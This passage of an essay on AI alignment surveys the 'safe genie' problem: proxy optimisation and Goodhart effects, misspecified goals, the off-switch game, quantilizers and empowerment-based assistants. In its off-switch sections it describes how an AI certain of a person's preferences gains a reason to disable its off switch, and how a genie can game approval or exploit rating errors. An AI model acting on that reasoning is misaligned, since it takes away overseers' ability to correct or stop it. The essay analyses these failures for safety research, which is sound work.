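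Barnes's proposal is meant for the common situation where there is too much evidence to show anyone. In the dog example, the program searches for written instructions that people find plausible in themselves and that also lead them to label the known photographs correctly. Its score for a set of instructions *z* is log prior(*z*) plus the sum of the log likelihoods of the labels given *z*, which is how a Bayesian would weigh a hypothesis. People then use the best instructions to label new photographs, so their labels are roughly those they would have given after studying all the data themselves. Barnes calls this a research proposal more than an algorithm. Nobody knows how to put everything a network has learned into a form that people can follow. A page of text might be enough for recognizing huskies, but it's far from clear that it would be enough for predicting protein folding. The alternative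 is also risky, because people who know less than the model they are supervising may approve plans that look good to them but have terrible consequences.

A wisher who can't follow the evidence can still judge the genie by its record. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes the two options open to any novice faced with experts who disagree: assessing the question directly or assessing the experts. The most useful record for the sick man would be of earlier choices that looked wrong to him but turned out well, because in those cases relying on the genie made a difference. Even a long record of such choices would prove little if a hostile genie could behave well until the stakes were high enough.

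The sick man doesn't need the genie to be infallible. Dorst, Levinstein, Salow and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, say that you defer to an expert when you would rather make any decision using her opinions than your own, and they prove that this is equivalent to always expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours. *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, who is somewhat overconfident whenever she says that she is 75% sure. If you have to decide whether to delegate before you hear what she thinks, you may still do at least as well on average by letting her choose, whatever the stakes. By this standard, the sick man could sensibly use the genie's estimates even if it was a little wrong about both treatments. But the standard concerns only the accuracy of the estimates, and assumes that whoever uses them is trying to get the patient what he wants, when a poisoner could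 use the same estimates to harm him.

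## A genie that shares the wisher's values

The sick man is safe with a genie only if it wants what he wants, however much it knows. Yudkowsky required a safe genie to share *all* of the wisher's judgement criteria. A genie that shared them exactly would rank every possible outcome as the wisher would, while one that nearly shared them, as an old friend or a carefully trained machine might, would rank a few outcomes differently. To set ignorance aside, we assume that both genies know all the relevant facts.

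### When the match is exact

On 26 November 2007, Anna Salamon argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that a genie might not be safe even if its values exactly matched the wisher's. She suggested that our judgements pick out good things partly because our options have been limited. She compared this to taste, which tracked health when people could eat only what they found or caught, but tracks it much less well in a sweet shop. A genie searches far beyond any options people have had, so it might find things that our judgement rates very highly but that aren't good.

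Nick Tarleton asked how anything can be valuable if it isn't valuable by our criteria. If "valuable" just means "ranked highly by our criteria", a genie that ranks outcomes by those criteria can't be wrong about which ones are valuable.

Salamon's comparison points to an answer, because people judge by more than one standard. A man with a sweet tooth also wants to keep his teeth. If he chooses toffee for dinner because he likes the taste, he can recognise by his own standards that he chose badly. A genie that copied only his taste for sweets would be bad for him, but Yudkowsky's genie would also copy his concern for his teeth, so it wouldn't serve the toffee.

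The objection counts against a genie whose values exactly match the wisher's only if an outcome could satisfy *all* of a person's standards and still be bad. That makes sense if some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Evolution would then be a reason to doubt our moral beliefs, since it shaped them by whether they helped our ancestors reproduce, which they could do without being true. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that this makes it harder even to state the problem of giving an AI the right values, and they favour a parliamentary approach to solving it.

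Even someone who thinks that nothing is valuable apart from our criteria can worry that our judgements will change over time. A man might study a full description of a life without effort, approve of it by every standard he now has, and find it unbearable after three years. If his criteria include how he would judge that life after living it, a genie that shared them exactly would foresee his misery and choose something else. If they include only his present rankings, the genie would give him the life he approved of, and he would later call it a disaster. His present judgement would then be a proxy for his later one, and it may have been reliable so far only because his options were ordinary.

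### Values that clash or do not scale

Another reader, Gray Area, objected that human morality may be inconsistent or naive. If so, a genie that copies it exactly will copy its faults.

Suppose a man prefers a quiet house to a large one, a large one to a sunny one, and a sunny one to a quiet one. He may never notice that his preferences are circular, because he moves only about every ten years and chooses from whatever is for sale. A genie that can build any house at any moment has no best one to give him, because whichever it builds, he will prefer to replace it with another.

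Naive rules work at the scale where people learned them. "Relieve pain whenever you can" is a good rule for someone with a first-aid kit. A genie that followed it without limit might abolish grief, though most people would want to grieve at a parent's funeral. Someone who holds the rule presumably has other values that conflict with abolishing grief, but may never have had to decide whether the rule or those values should give way.

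One reply is to have the genie follow Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition instead. But that replaces the wisher's actual criteria with improved ones, so the genie would no longer exactly match the wisher.

### Choosing the highest score

Nobody knows how to build a genie whose values exactly match the wisher's, so a real genie would act on a proxy for them. The usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the example of a university department that measures its research success by counting publications. At first, trying to publish more improves the research, but later the department's members flood the journals with variations of the same paper.

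A simple model shows part of what goes wrong. Let *V* be the true value of an option to the wisher, *X* the genie's error about it, and *U* = *V* + *X* the score the genie gives it. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and about two-thirds of cases between −1 and 1. The genie scores every option and picks the highest. Because value and error vary equally, the true value of an option is on average half its score.

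| Options searched | Score of the genie's choice | True value of that choice | True value an exact match would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The near match's choice is always worth only half its score, and it falls further behind the exact match's choice as the search grows. But the wisher still gains from a larger search, because the true value of the near match's choice rises from 1.8 to 2.7. If every proxy worked like this, nobody would need to fear a powerful genie that nearly shared their values.

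### When a few errors are enormous

This result depends on how the errors are distributed. The bell curve has light tails, so very large errors are extraordinarily rare. With a heavy-tailed distribution, large errors are still uncommon, but their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. Wealth has heavy tails, so many people are a hundred times as rich as their neighbours, whereas height has light tails and never varies that much between people.

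Suppose each error is now 1 divided by the square root of a random number between 0 and 1. Three-quarters of these errors are between 1 and 2, but one in ten thousand is above 100. Searching more options now makes the genie less useful. The best-scoring option out of 100 has an average true value of only about 0.3, and the best out of 10,000 averages about 0.03. In the larger search, the top option nearly always scores highest because of a huge error, which is unrelated to its true value.

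Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this for a class of cases in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They study how the average true value of options that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If error and value are independent, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the value's, that average falls back to the average of all options. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

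They call the first result "catastrophic Goodhart", but it means only that the genie does no better than someone choosing at random. How bad that is depends on the options. A chatbot that picks at random from its ordinary answers will usually say something tolerable, but a genie that picks at random from all the ways of getting a woman out of a burning building might well kill her.

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model to get high ratings often penalise it for drifting from the original model, and they measure this drift by KL divergence. If rating errors have heavy tails, a model can get a very high average rating without improving and with almost no drift. For example, it could behave normally except for one answer in a million, which the rating system wrongly scores at ten million. Those rare answers would add 10 to its average rating.

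To see whether real errors look like this, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, programs that learn to predict human ratings. They looked at the scores for tens of thousands of random or machine-written strings and also searched for strings with very high scores. The results were consistent with light tails, though one set was ambiguous and the search couldn't cover every possible string.

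Earlier measurements were less reassuring. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models from the GPT-3 generation against an imperfect reward model. When training pushed a model too far from its starting point, its performance by the true standard began to fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value weren't independent.

They give an example where the error averages zero and has light tails. True value again follows the bell curve. The genie scores options with a true value above 1 or below −1 perfectly, but its errors on the mediocre options in between have a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 or more is then over a million times more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large positive error than from an option worth 6 or more. However high the threshold, the option the genie finds will almost certainly be worth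 no more than 1.

True value can fall if whatever causes the error also causes the harm. The Outcome Pump's explosion scored so well because it was violent, and that violence would also kill the wisher's mother.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Scarcity can link high scores to harm in the same way, without any explosion. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can raise those in its goal by taking resources from the rest.

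Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Suppose, with invented starting figures, that the robot's goal counts only revenue and quality, and none of the four can fall below 0.

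| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the robot makes the designer better off, because revenue and quality started too low. It then continues past the best point and leaves the designer worse off than at the start. Its own score rises the whole time, so the designer can't tell from the score when the robot has gone too far.

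Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to improve something in its goal. Their main theorem gives a condition under which utility can end up below any given level. Roughly, moving the world ever further in any direction must eventually make it either impossible or worse than that level. When this condition holds, optimizing *any* proxy that omits an attribute can push utility below that level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

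Neth objects that this condition fails to capture when proxies do harm, partly because of the proviso. Suppose someone values happiness and beauty equally, neither can go below 0, and 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty can't exceed 20. A genie that cares only about happiness will raise it to about 4.25 and reduce beauty to 0. Someone who started with 3 of each ends up worse off, since their total drops from 6 to about 4.25, while someone who started with 2 of each ends up slightly better off, since their total rises from 4. The theorem's condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only one ends badly.

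The condition also rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Neth points out that proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Such a limit is reassuring only if it is fairly high, and the lower limit for the mother's health is death.

The model allows some solutions. If the robot can keep every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any gain on its own goal is a real gain, but it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The person can also keep updating the goal to include whichever attributes currently matter most to them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this produces steady improvement if the robot moves slowly enough and sacrifices things only to use the freed resources for its goal. If the robot can waste things freely, only switching it off at once is guaranteed to avoid a loss.

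Even a genie that cares about everything the wisher cares about might do so in the wrong proportions. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. It could cook a few excellent meals, a fair number of decent ones, or a huge number of terrible ones. The owners want a compromise. An AI that gives enough weight to quantity will choose the terrible meals, even though it would make them taste better if it could do so without cooking fewer.

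They prove that, when resources are limited, this sort of mismatch can be as bad as the worst outcome on the frontier, which is the set of outcomes where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. It can't be worse than that, because a genie that cares about all the right things never passes up an improvement that makes nothing else worse. For the restaurant, the worst frontier outcome is dreadful food for everyone. If the genie controlled more than a restaurant, the worst frontier outcome could be much worse.

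### One wrong score

The same authors also ask how closely a genie's values must match a person's to rule out the worst outcome. They imagine researchers who can train an AI until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, after which it starts acting in the world.

They define an optimizer in general terms, using a goal *g* that gives each state of the world a score, a starting distribution *p* that gives the probability of each state if the agent does nothing, and a power *k*. At *k* = 0 the probabilities are the same as in *p*. As *k* grows, the average score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states with the highest possible scores. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which makes the probability of each state *x* proportional to *p*(*x*) × e^(*k* × *g*(*x*)). The Outcome Pump works in much the same way.

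Let *f* be the human value of each state. A goal *g* is *catastrophic* for *f* if, for every optimizer and every starting distribution, the average of *f* falls to its lowest possible value as *k* grows. If the average only has to end up at or below some level η, *g* is η-catastrophic. The definition is strict, because a goal that some optimizers could pursue safely doesn't count as catastrophic.

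In the simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and the human and the AI each score every state from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that they disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. If humans score some states higher than others but give none a 1, a catastrophic goal can meet this guarantee whenever β allows even one disagreement. An example is a goal that matches the human scores on every state except the worst, which it scores 1. An AI with this goal prefers the worst state to all others and, with enough power, will bring it about.

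People are safer when they consider more states perfect. If the AI agreed that some state deserved a perfect 1, no other state could score higher, and at least one optimizer would go there. A catastrophic goal therefore has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one (assuming human scores take at least three different values). In a world with a million states, of which humans consider a thousand perfect, such a goal needs at least 1,001 disagreements with human scores.

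Their illustration is a railway junction where an AI sets the switches for two trains.

| Outcome | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI scores three of the four outcomes correctly, so it passes any test that allows a quarter of its scores to be wrong. The result depends on the AI's power and on how likely a crash was to begin with. The next table shows the results for a Boltzmann optimizer when all four outcomes start out equally likely, and when a crash starts out at one in a million and the other three outcomes split the remaining probability equally.

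| Power *k* | Chance of a crash (equal start) | Average human value | Chance of a crash (one-in-a-million start) | Average human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | almost 0 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 200 | practically 100% | almost 0 | 99.9% | almost 0 |

In the second case, the AI looks excellent at a power of 10, because it raises the average human value from 0.67 to 0.87 and the trains almost never crash. Nobody watching it would learn that it assigns crashes the highest value, but at a power of 200 it causes one almost every time.

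Two on/off switches have only four settings, so testing every outcome is easy. Twenty switches have more than a million, and a test that rules out every catastrophic goal must detect even one setting that a goal scores wrongly.

In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough. Cross and colleagues let states vary smoothly, as the positions of atoms do, and suppose that training makes human and AI scores very unlikely to differ by more than a small tolerance at a randomly chosen state. Even if the tolerance is 0.01 and the chance of exceeding it is one in a billion, a catastrophic goal can pass. Its scores closely match human scores almost everywhere but spike at the worst state, and the spike can be so thin that random testing will almost certainly miss it.

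### How likely a catastrophic match is

These theorems prove that some goals that pass the test are catastrophic, but they don't show how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues emphasise this, and admit that the goal with the thin spike isn't particularly natural. They expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to agree well with human values. To calculate a probability, someone would have to specify how likely training is to produce each possible goal. An obvious way to do this is to assume that training favours simple goals, but what counts as simple depends on the choice of programming language, as it did for the readings of the dieter.

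The answer can change completely with the assumptions. Suppose training replaces exactly one of the four railway scores, chosen at random, with a random number between 0 and 1. The AI will prefer the crash only if the crash's score is the one replaced (one chance in four) and the new score is above 0.9 (one in ten), so the probability is 2.5%.

Now suppose there are a million outcomes, the best is worth 0.9, and training gets a random 0.1% of the scores wrong in the same way. About a hundred outcomes will have a mistaken score above 0.9. A powerful AI will choose one of them, so the wisher gets an essentially random outcome, even though the AI's scores match the wisher's for 99.9% of outcomes.

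Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, explain why a lottery among outcomes could be so dangerous. They compare a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal. A clumsy agent's random actions mostly do little, so the first robot falls over and lies on the floor. The superintelligent robot does everything it can to bring about the outcome its goal scores highest, and the resulting world may look nothing like ours. An outcome drawn at random from everything a powerful agent could bring about would probably have no place for people.

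They give conditions under which virtually any fixed goal that depends only on outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. In their model, the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible plan for its goal, while the designer has to fix the goal without that knowledge. The model doesn't cover an agent that searches less thoroughly, or a designer who can see what is happening and change the goal.

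Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flaws in their goals have been benign, and that designers can typically fix the goal. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable. For example, the railway AI that started with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash was useful at a power of 10 and deadly at 200. For similar reasons, Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of always taking the best.

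The tests in their finite and continuous models count how often the AI is badly wrong, but the size of its largest possible error matters more. If no score is off by more than 0.05, the outcome the AI ranks highest can be at most 0.1 worse than the best one available, because the AI can overrate its choice by at most 0.05 and underrate the best by at most 0.05. A railway AI with slightly wrong scores for all four outcomes would disagree with its operators about every outcome and still send both trains straight on, while one that scored only the crash wrongly, but ranked it highest, would kill people.

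This also affects Morrison's claim that the only safe genie is yourself. Nobody exactly matches the person they will be tomorrow, so a man could fail the test against himself if it only counted disagreements. But he mostly changes his mind about options he rated almost equally, and he is very unlikely to wake up thinking that his mother should be in the fire. Another agent whose errors were equally small would be about as safe for him, but its maker would have to be sure that its errors stayed small for outcomes nobody had tested.

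## Genies that ask, can be stopped, or do less

The maker of a genie can rarely be sure that its errors will stay small everywhere, but may be able to limit the harm they do. The genie could do only limited jobs, check with the wisher, or let her stop it. Stuart Armstrong proposed looking for "nearly safe" genies in an early comment on Yudkowsky's post, ten years before he and Mindermann published their theorem about wants. He called the search for a totally safe genie a pipe dream.

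### Nearly safe genies and limited jobs

One of Armstrong's examples was a safe genie with some random noise added. The other was a genie that borrows a random living person's moral code before each decision, and its safety depends on how many decisions it makes. Suppose one person in a thousand has a moral code that would permit a disaster. Over three decisions, the chance of drawing such a person at least once is about 0.3%, which a desperate wisher might accept. Over five thousand decisions, it is more than 99%.

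Armstrong suspected that nearly safe genies outnumber safe ones. Even if he is right, nearly safe genies could be very hard to find, because dangerous genies presumably outnumber both. His suggestion is useful mainly because it lets designers look for something other than a perfect copy of the wisher's values.

Yudkowsky's main candidate is a genie that carries out limited tasks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task as something that a bounded amount of effort can finish, so at some point more effort must stop improving the result's score. The Outcome Pump breaks this rule because its future function keeps rewarding greater distance. If every distance from 30 metres up had counted equally, the ordinary rescue in the earlier example would have stayed a hundred times more likely than the explosion.

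A limited task also needs less description. Telling a machine how to cure cancer without killing the patients or causing other damage is hard, but probably easier than telling it everything people value. The machine needs only enough power for the job, and it can ask questions along the way. Arbital suggests that building such a genie instead of a machine that runs the world on its own judgment might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

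The genie still has to leave everything else alone while it does the task. Designers call this low impact, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be much easier to specify than all of human value. His example is a genie that makes a burrito, avoids needless side effects, and reports any large effects it expects so that someone can check them. The genie doesn't have to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of machines making burritos. But he warns that a careless definition of low impact could lead a machine to reorganise the whole universe to minimise its impact.

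An obedient genie also tempts its owner to misuse it. The makers of a machine that pursued everyone's good would have a chance to abuse it mostly while they were building it, but the owner of a genie that takes orders has that chance every day. Limiting the genie's impact protects other people from side effects, but it does not protect them from a wisher who wants to harm them.

### A genie with an off switch

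Another approach is to build a genie that is uncertain about what the wisher wants. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same world and share the goal of getting the person what she wants. Only she knows what that is, so the machine has a reason to watch and listen to her.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this idea to work out when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal tends to have a reason to resist, even if nobody programmed it to fear death, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

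In the game, the genie has thought of an action and moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the wisher what it proposes and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off, and being off is worth 0 to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information. The action's value is set by chance before the genie moves, and the wisher knows that value but the genie doesn't. If she tries to switch the genie off, that is evidence the action is bad.

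Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 on average. If the genie waits for her decision and she never makes a mistake, she permits the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8 on average. The genie waits because that serves her better, so it doesn't need a separate rule about obedience.

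Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a wisher who always chooses correctly is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the genie thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because the wisher's choice gives the genie free and reliable information, which can't make a decision worse on average.

Real people make mistakes, as the studies of people's own choices found. Suppose the wisher stops a good action with probability *e* and permits a bad one with the same probability. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*.

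| How often she is wrong | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | What the genie should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4 | Wait |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 | Wait |
| 20% | 5.6 | 4 | Wait |
| One time in three | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | Act |

Waiting is better until she is wrong one time in three. This is a generous allowance, though it depends on the figures. (Someone who vetoed plans only as accurately as relatives predict patients' treatment choices, with 32% wrong, would just qualify.)

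People tend to be more careful when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the probability that she permits an action worth *U* at 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 10, she stops the good action 27% of the time but permits the bad one only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4.

Some people shouldn't have access to the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it ought to do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving properly, so it would be irresponsible to give the child the switch.

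The designer also can't make the genie safer just by making it as unsure as possible. A genie that has no idea what the wisher wants can't propose anything useful. In the paper's simulations, extra uncertainty made machines more likely to wait but less useful, and they lost more usefulness when they had more actions to choose from.

### When the genie has learned all it can

Suppose the genie becomes certain that the action is worth +10. Acting is then worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), so any chance that she will wrongly veto the action gives the genie a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a genie certain of her preferences should wait only if she never chooses wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for several kinds of imperfect reasoner. The machine must be uncertain to leave its switch alone,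 even when the person judges outcomes on several scales at once, as the teacher judged years of life and her voice.

A genie that believes it has learned all it can about you gains nothing by asking you. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

The genie may even be unsure whether the action is good and still have no reason to ask. In the first example, suppose it can predict whether the wisher would veto. It can then act only when she would have agreed, and get the same 8 − 12*e* without consulting her. If it can also recognise her mistakes, it can overrule them and get 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model her decision is the genie's only source of information about what she wants. A genie with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide.

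If the genie is right about her, this does her little harm. The danger is that it has interpreted all the evidence using a wrong assumption. Suppose it has concluded that the dieter loves cake and merely enjoys talking about diets. When she tells it to stop bringing cake, it will treat this as more talk, and watching her for another ten years won't correct it. The genie considers only the possibilities its designers gave it, so if they left out the right one, it can become completely confident in a wrong one.

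The genie in the off-switch game accepts correction because it doesn't fully know the person's mind, and this reason weakens as it learns. That is a problem for Morrison's assumption that a safe genie must know a person's total mind. If a genie really had that knowledge, and could tell her wants from her lapses, she would hardly need the switch. But a genie that wrongly believed it had that knowledge would have no reason to leave the switch working, and she would need it badly. When a genie stops asking, she may be unable to tell whether it knows her mind or only thinks it does.

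One reply is that people care about being obeyed, and a genie that knew everything about the wisher would know this too. Suppose an action is certain to bring her a gain of 10, but she counts being overruled as a loss of 5. Acting without permission is then worth 5 to her, while waiting for permission is worth 9 on average if she wrongly refuses one time in ten. The genie should wait unless she would wrongly refuse more than half the time. This is a good reason to give weight to her wish for control. But the genie must also have learned that wish correctly, and it may have misread it if it has misread her other wants.

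### Orders you would have given

If a genie can predict the wisher's answers, perhaps she doesn't need to give them. Paul Christiano defended this idea in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital. He starts with a genie that behaves safely with a person involved, then imagines a "pseudo-genie" that consults her only occasionally. The rest of the time, it predicts her response and acts as if she had given it.

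Christiano thought that people would have to do something like this eventually. A genie that needs a human for every important decision is slow, and even slower if the human needs advice from other genies before answering. He also thought the risk was modest. Predicting everything a person values is hard, but it's easy to predict that they wouldn't give an order that would obviously kill them. He expected most wrong predictions to lead to ordinary mistakes, not to a machine that cleverly pursues some alien goal.

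He claimed that the pseudo-genie will cause no catastrophe unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have caused a catastrophe anyway. He also made the stronger claim that if the person behaves sensibly, only an *obviously and badly* wrong prediction could add a new danger. He set aside one exception, in which the machine makes absurd predictions because it suspects that it is in a simulation.

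Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weaker claim. He doubted that the genies people ought to build could reliably predict orders at the moments that matter most. He also pointed out that someone who has actually answered the last 99 questions may answer the next one differently from someone who has answered none.

His main objection to the stronger claim was that a mistake obvious to a person can still be reasonable for the machine. He imagines ten barrels that a human can look into and a machine can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The machine predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The human finds this error ridiculous, but nothing in the machine's evidence suggested white. The white balls stand for aspects of human values that earlier answers don't reveal.

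Yudkowsky also worried about small errors that add up. If a person has a 1% chance of making an important remark in each round of orders, she has a 63% chance of making it at least once in a hundred independent rounds. But a machine that always predicts the most likely response will never predict the remark, because in any single round she probably won't make it. The machine could fix this by choosing each response at random according to its predicted probability. That wouldn't help if its probabilities were slightly wrong and the predicted orders drifted further from the real ones over a million rounds.

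Christiano is persuasive about everyday orders, and occasional real questions would catch many lasting errors. If the pseudo-genie consults the wisher at random once in a hundred decisions, a persistent misunderstanding will last for about a hundred decisions on average before she has a chance to correct it. That delay is tolerable for decisions about burritos, but not if one of the decisions can't be undone. The genie would always have to ask about irreversible decisions, and would have to recognise them in time.

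### Questioning the genie about its plan

Jiro, the commenter who thought the hardest cases usually matter least, suggested questioning the genie about its plan before letting it act. The wisher would have rejected a plan to blow up the gas main as soon as he heard it, so asking one question would have saved his mother. The reply was that people can't judge consequences that are unlike anything they know.

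The reply is right about some plans. Someone who asks for a cure for cancer may get ten thousand pages of chemistry that she can't follow, but she can still ask whether the cure will kill anyone and reject it if the genie truthfully says yes. If it truthfully says no, she still won't know about the outcomes she didn't think to ask about, and people seldom think of outcomes they have never encountered. She also has to trust the genie to answer honestly and to mean the same thing by its words as she does.

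How safe this is depends on how the genie uses her answers. If it aims at a cure and uses her objections to discard bad plans, each objection makes it safer. If it only wants her to say yes, it will look for whatever she is most likely to approve by mistake, much like the genie that was after the wisher's thanks. Persistence alone can also get a harmful plan approved. If she misses the flaw in one harmful plan in twenty and the genie proposes fifty different ones, the chance that she approves at least one is about 92%. Arbital's list of remaining work includes deciding what the genie should ask about and having it explain things without trying to be as convincing as possible.

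### Choosing among ordinary plans

People are better at judging familiar plans than strange ones, so a designer could have the genie choose from plans that people might have thought of themselves. This is the idea behind quantilizers, which Cross and colleagues favour.

Let γ(*a*) be the probability that an ordinary rescuer would take action *a*, and let *q* be a fraction between 0 and 1. A quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to *q*. It then picks one of these at random, so the probability that it takes a kept action is

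*Q*(*a*) = γ(*a*)/*q*,

and it never takes any of the others. (If the cut-off falls in the middle of an action's probability, it keeps only part of that probability.)

The quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely as an ordinary rescuer to take any given action. So it does at most 1/*q* times as much harm on average, however badly the score measures what the wisher wants.

Suppose one ordinary rescue attempt in a million involves blowing up the building, which gets the highest score. The scores of the other attempts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

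| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average score, apart from explosions | Chance of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies ordinary rescuers) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 (takes the top score) | – | Certain |

A *q* of 0.1 already gives a much better rescue than usual, with very little danger. Each further tenfold reduction in *q* improves the score slightly and multiplies the risk by ten.

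The same limit applies to good actions. If only one rescuer in a million would have found the way to save the mother, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 finds it at most once in ten thousand attempts. It is therefore a poor choice for the wishes people would most want a genie to grant. The risk also builds up with use, so at the same *q*, a genie that made a hundred such decisions a day could cause an explosion about every hundred days. Someone also has to supply the ordinary behaviour, which is easy for rescues but harder for jobs nobody has done.

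### Keeping a person's options open

A genie could also help without any opinion about what the wisher wants. It could try to give her as much control as possible over what happens next and leave her to use it. Researchers call this control *empowerment* and usually measure it by the information that her action *A* gives about the later state of the world *S*:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*).

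Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about what will happen, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once you know what the person did. Suppose a woman in a hall is equally likely to try any of four doors, each leading to a different room. If you know which door she tried, you know exactly where she will be, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a helpful robot carries her to the sitting room whichever door she tries, her empowerment is 0.

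The original definition of empowerment uses the highest score she could get from any way of acting. Recent work mostly uses *effective* empowerment, which depends on how she actually behaves. This is easier to estimate, but if she always takes the garden door, you learn nothing new from her action, so she scores 0 however many doors are open.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) proved that, over a long enough period, a person with high effective empowerment must do at least fairly well on average across all her possible goals. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over every state of the world. That assumption may be harmless for the woman in the hall, but for the mother in the fire it makes staying in the flames as likely a goal as getting out.

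They tested their method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, using a simulated cook trained to imitate human players rather than real people. The helper tried to increase the cook's empowerment. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91. With a helper that inferred the cook's goals, the score was 39, lower than the 69 with a helper that moved at random. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the score was 8.4 with the empowerment helper and 6.0 with each of the others.

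Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested a coding assistant with real people. It suggests code as a programmer types, and learns to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. A language model finds that point by estimating how likely each continuation is. The training examples for the main study ended before the probability of the whole continuation fell below one in sixteen.

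Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one that could suggest only short passages, and 78% preferred the trained assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. Some of its advantage may have come from interrupting less. In separate tests with a simulated programmer, it did better than assistants trained to make suggestions of fixed or random length, so stopping at the right point probably helped too. All the tests used competition problems, where a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes.

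### Whose options, and which ones

A helper that gives one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated worlds of 25 squares. An assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. The assistant's training took no account of the bystander. The table gives the share of randomly generated layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

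| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
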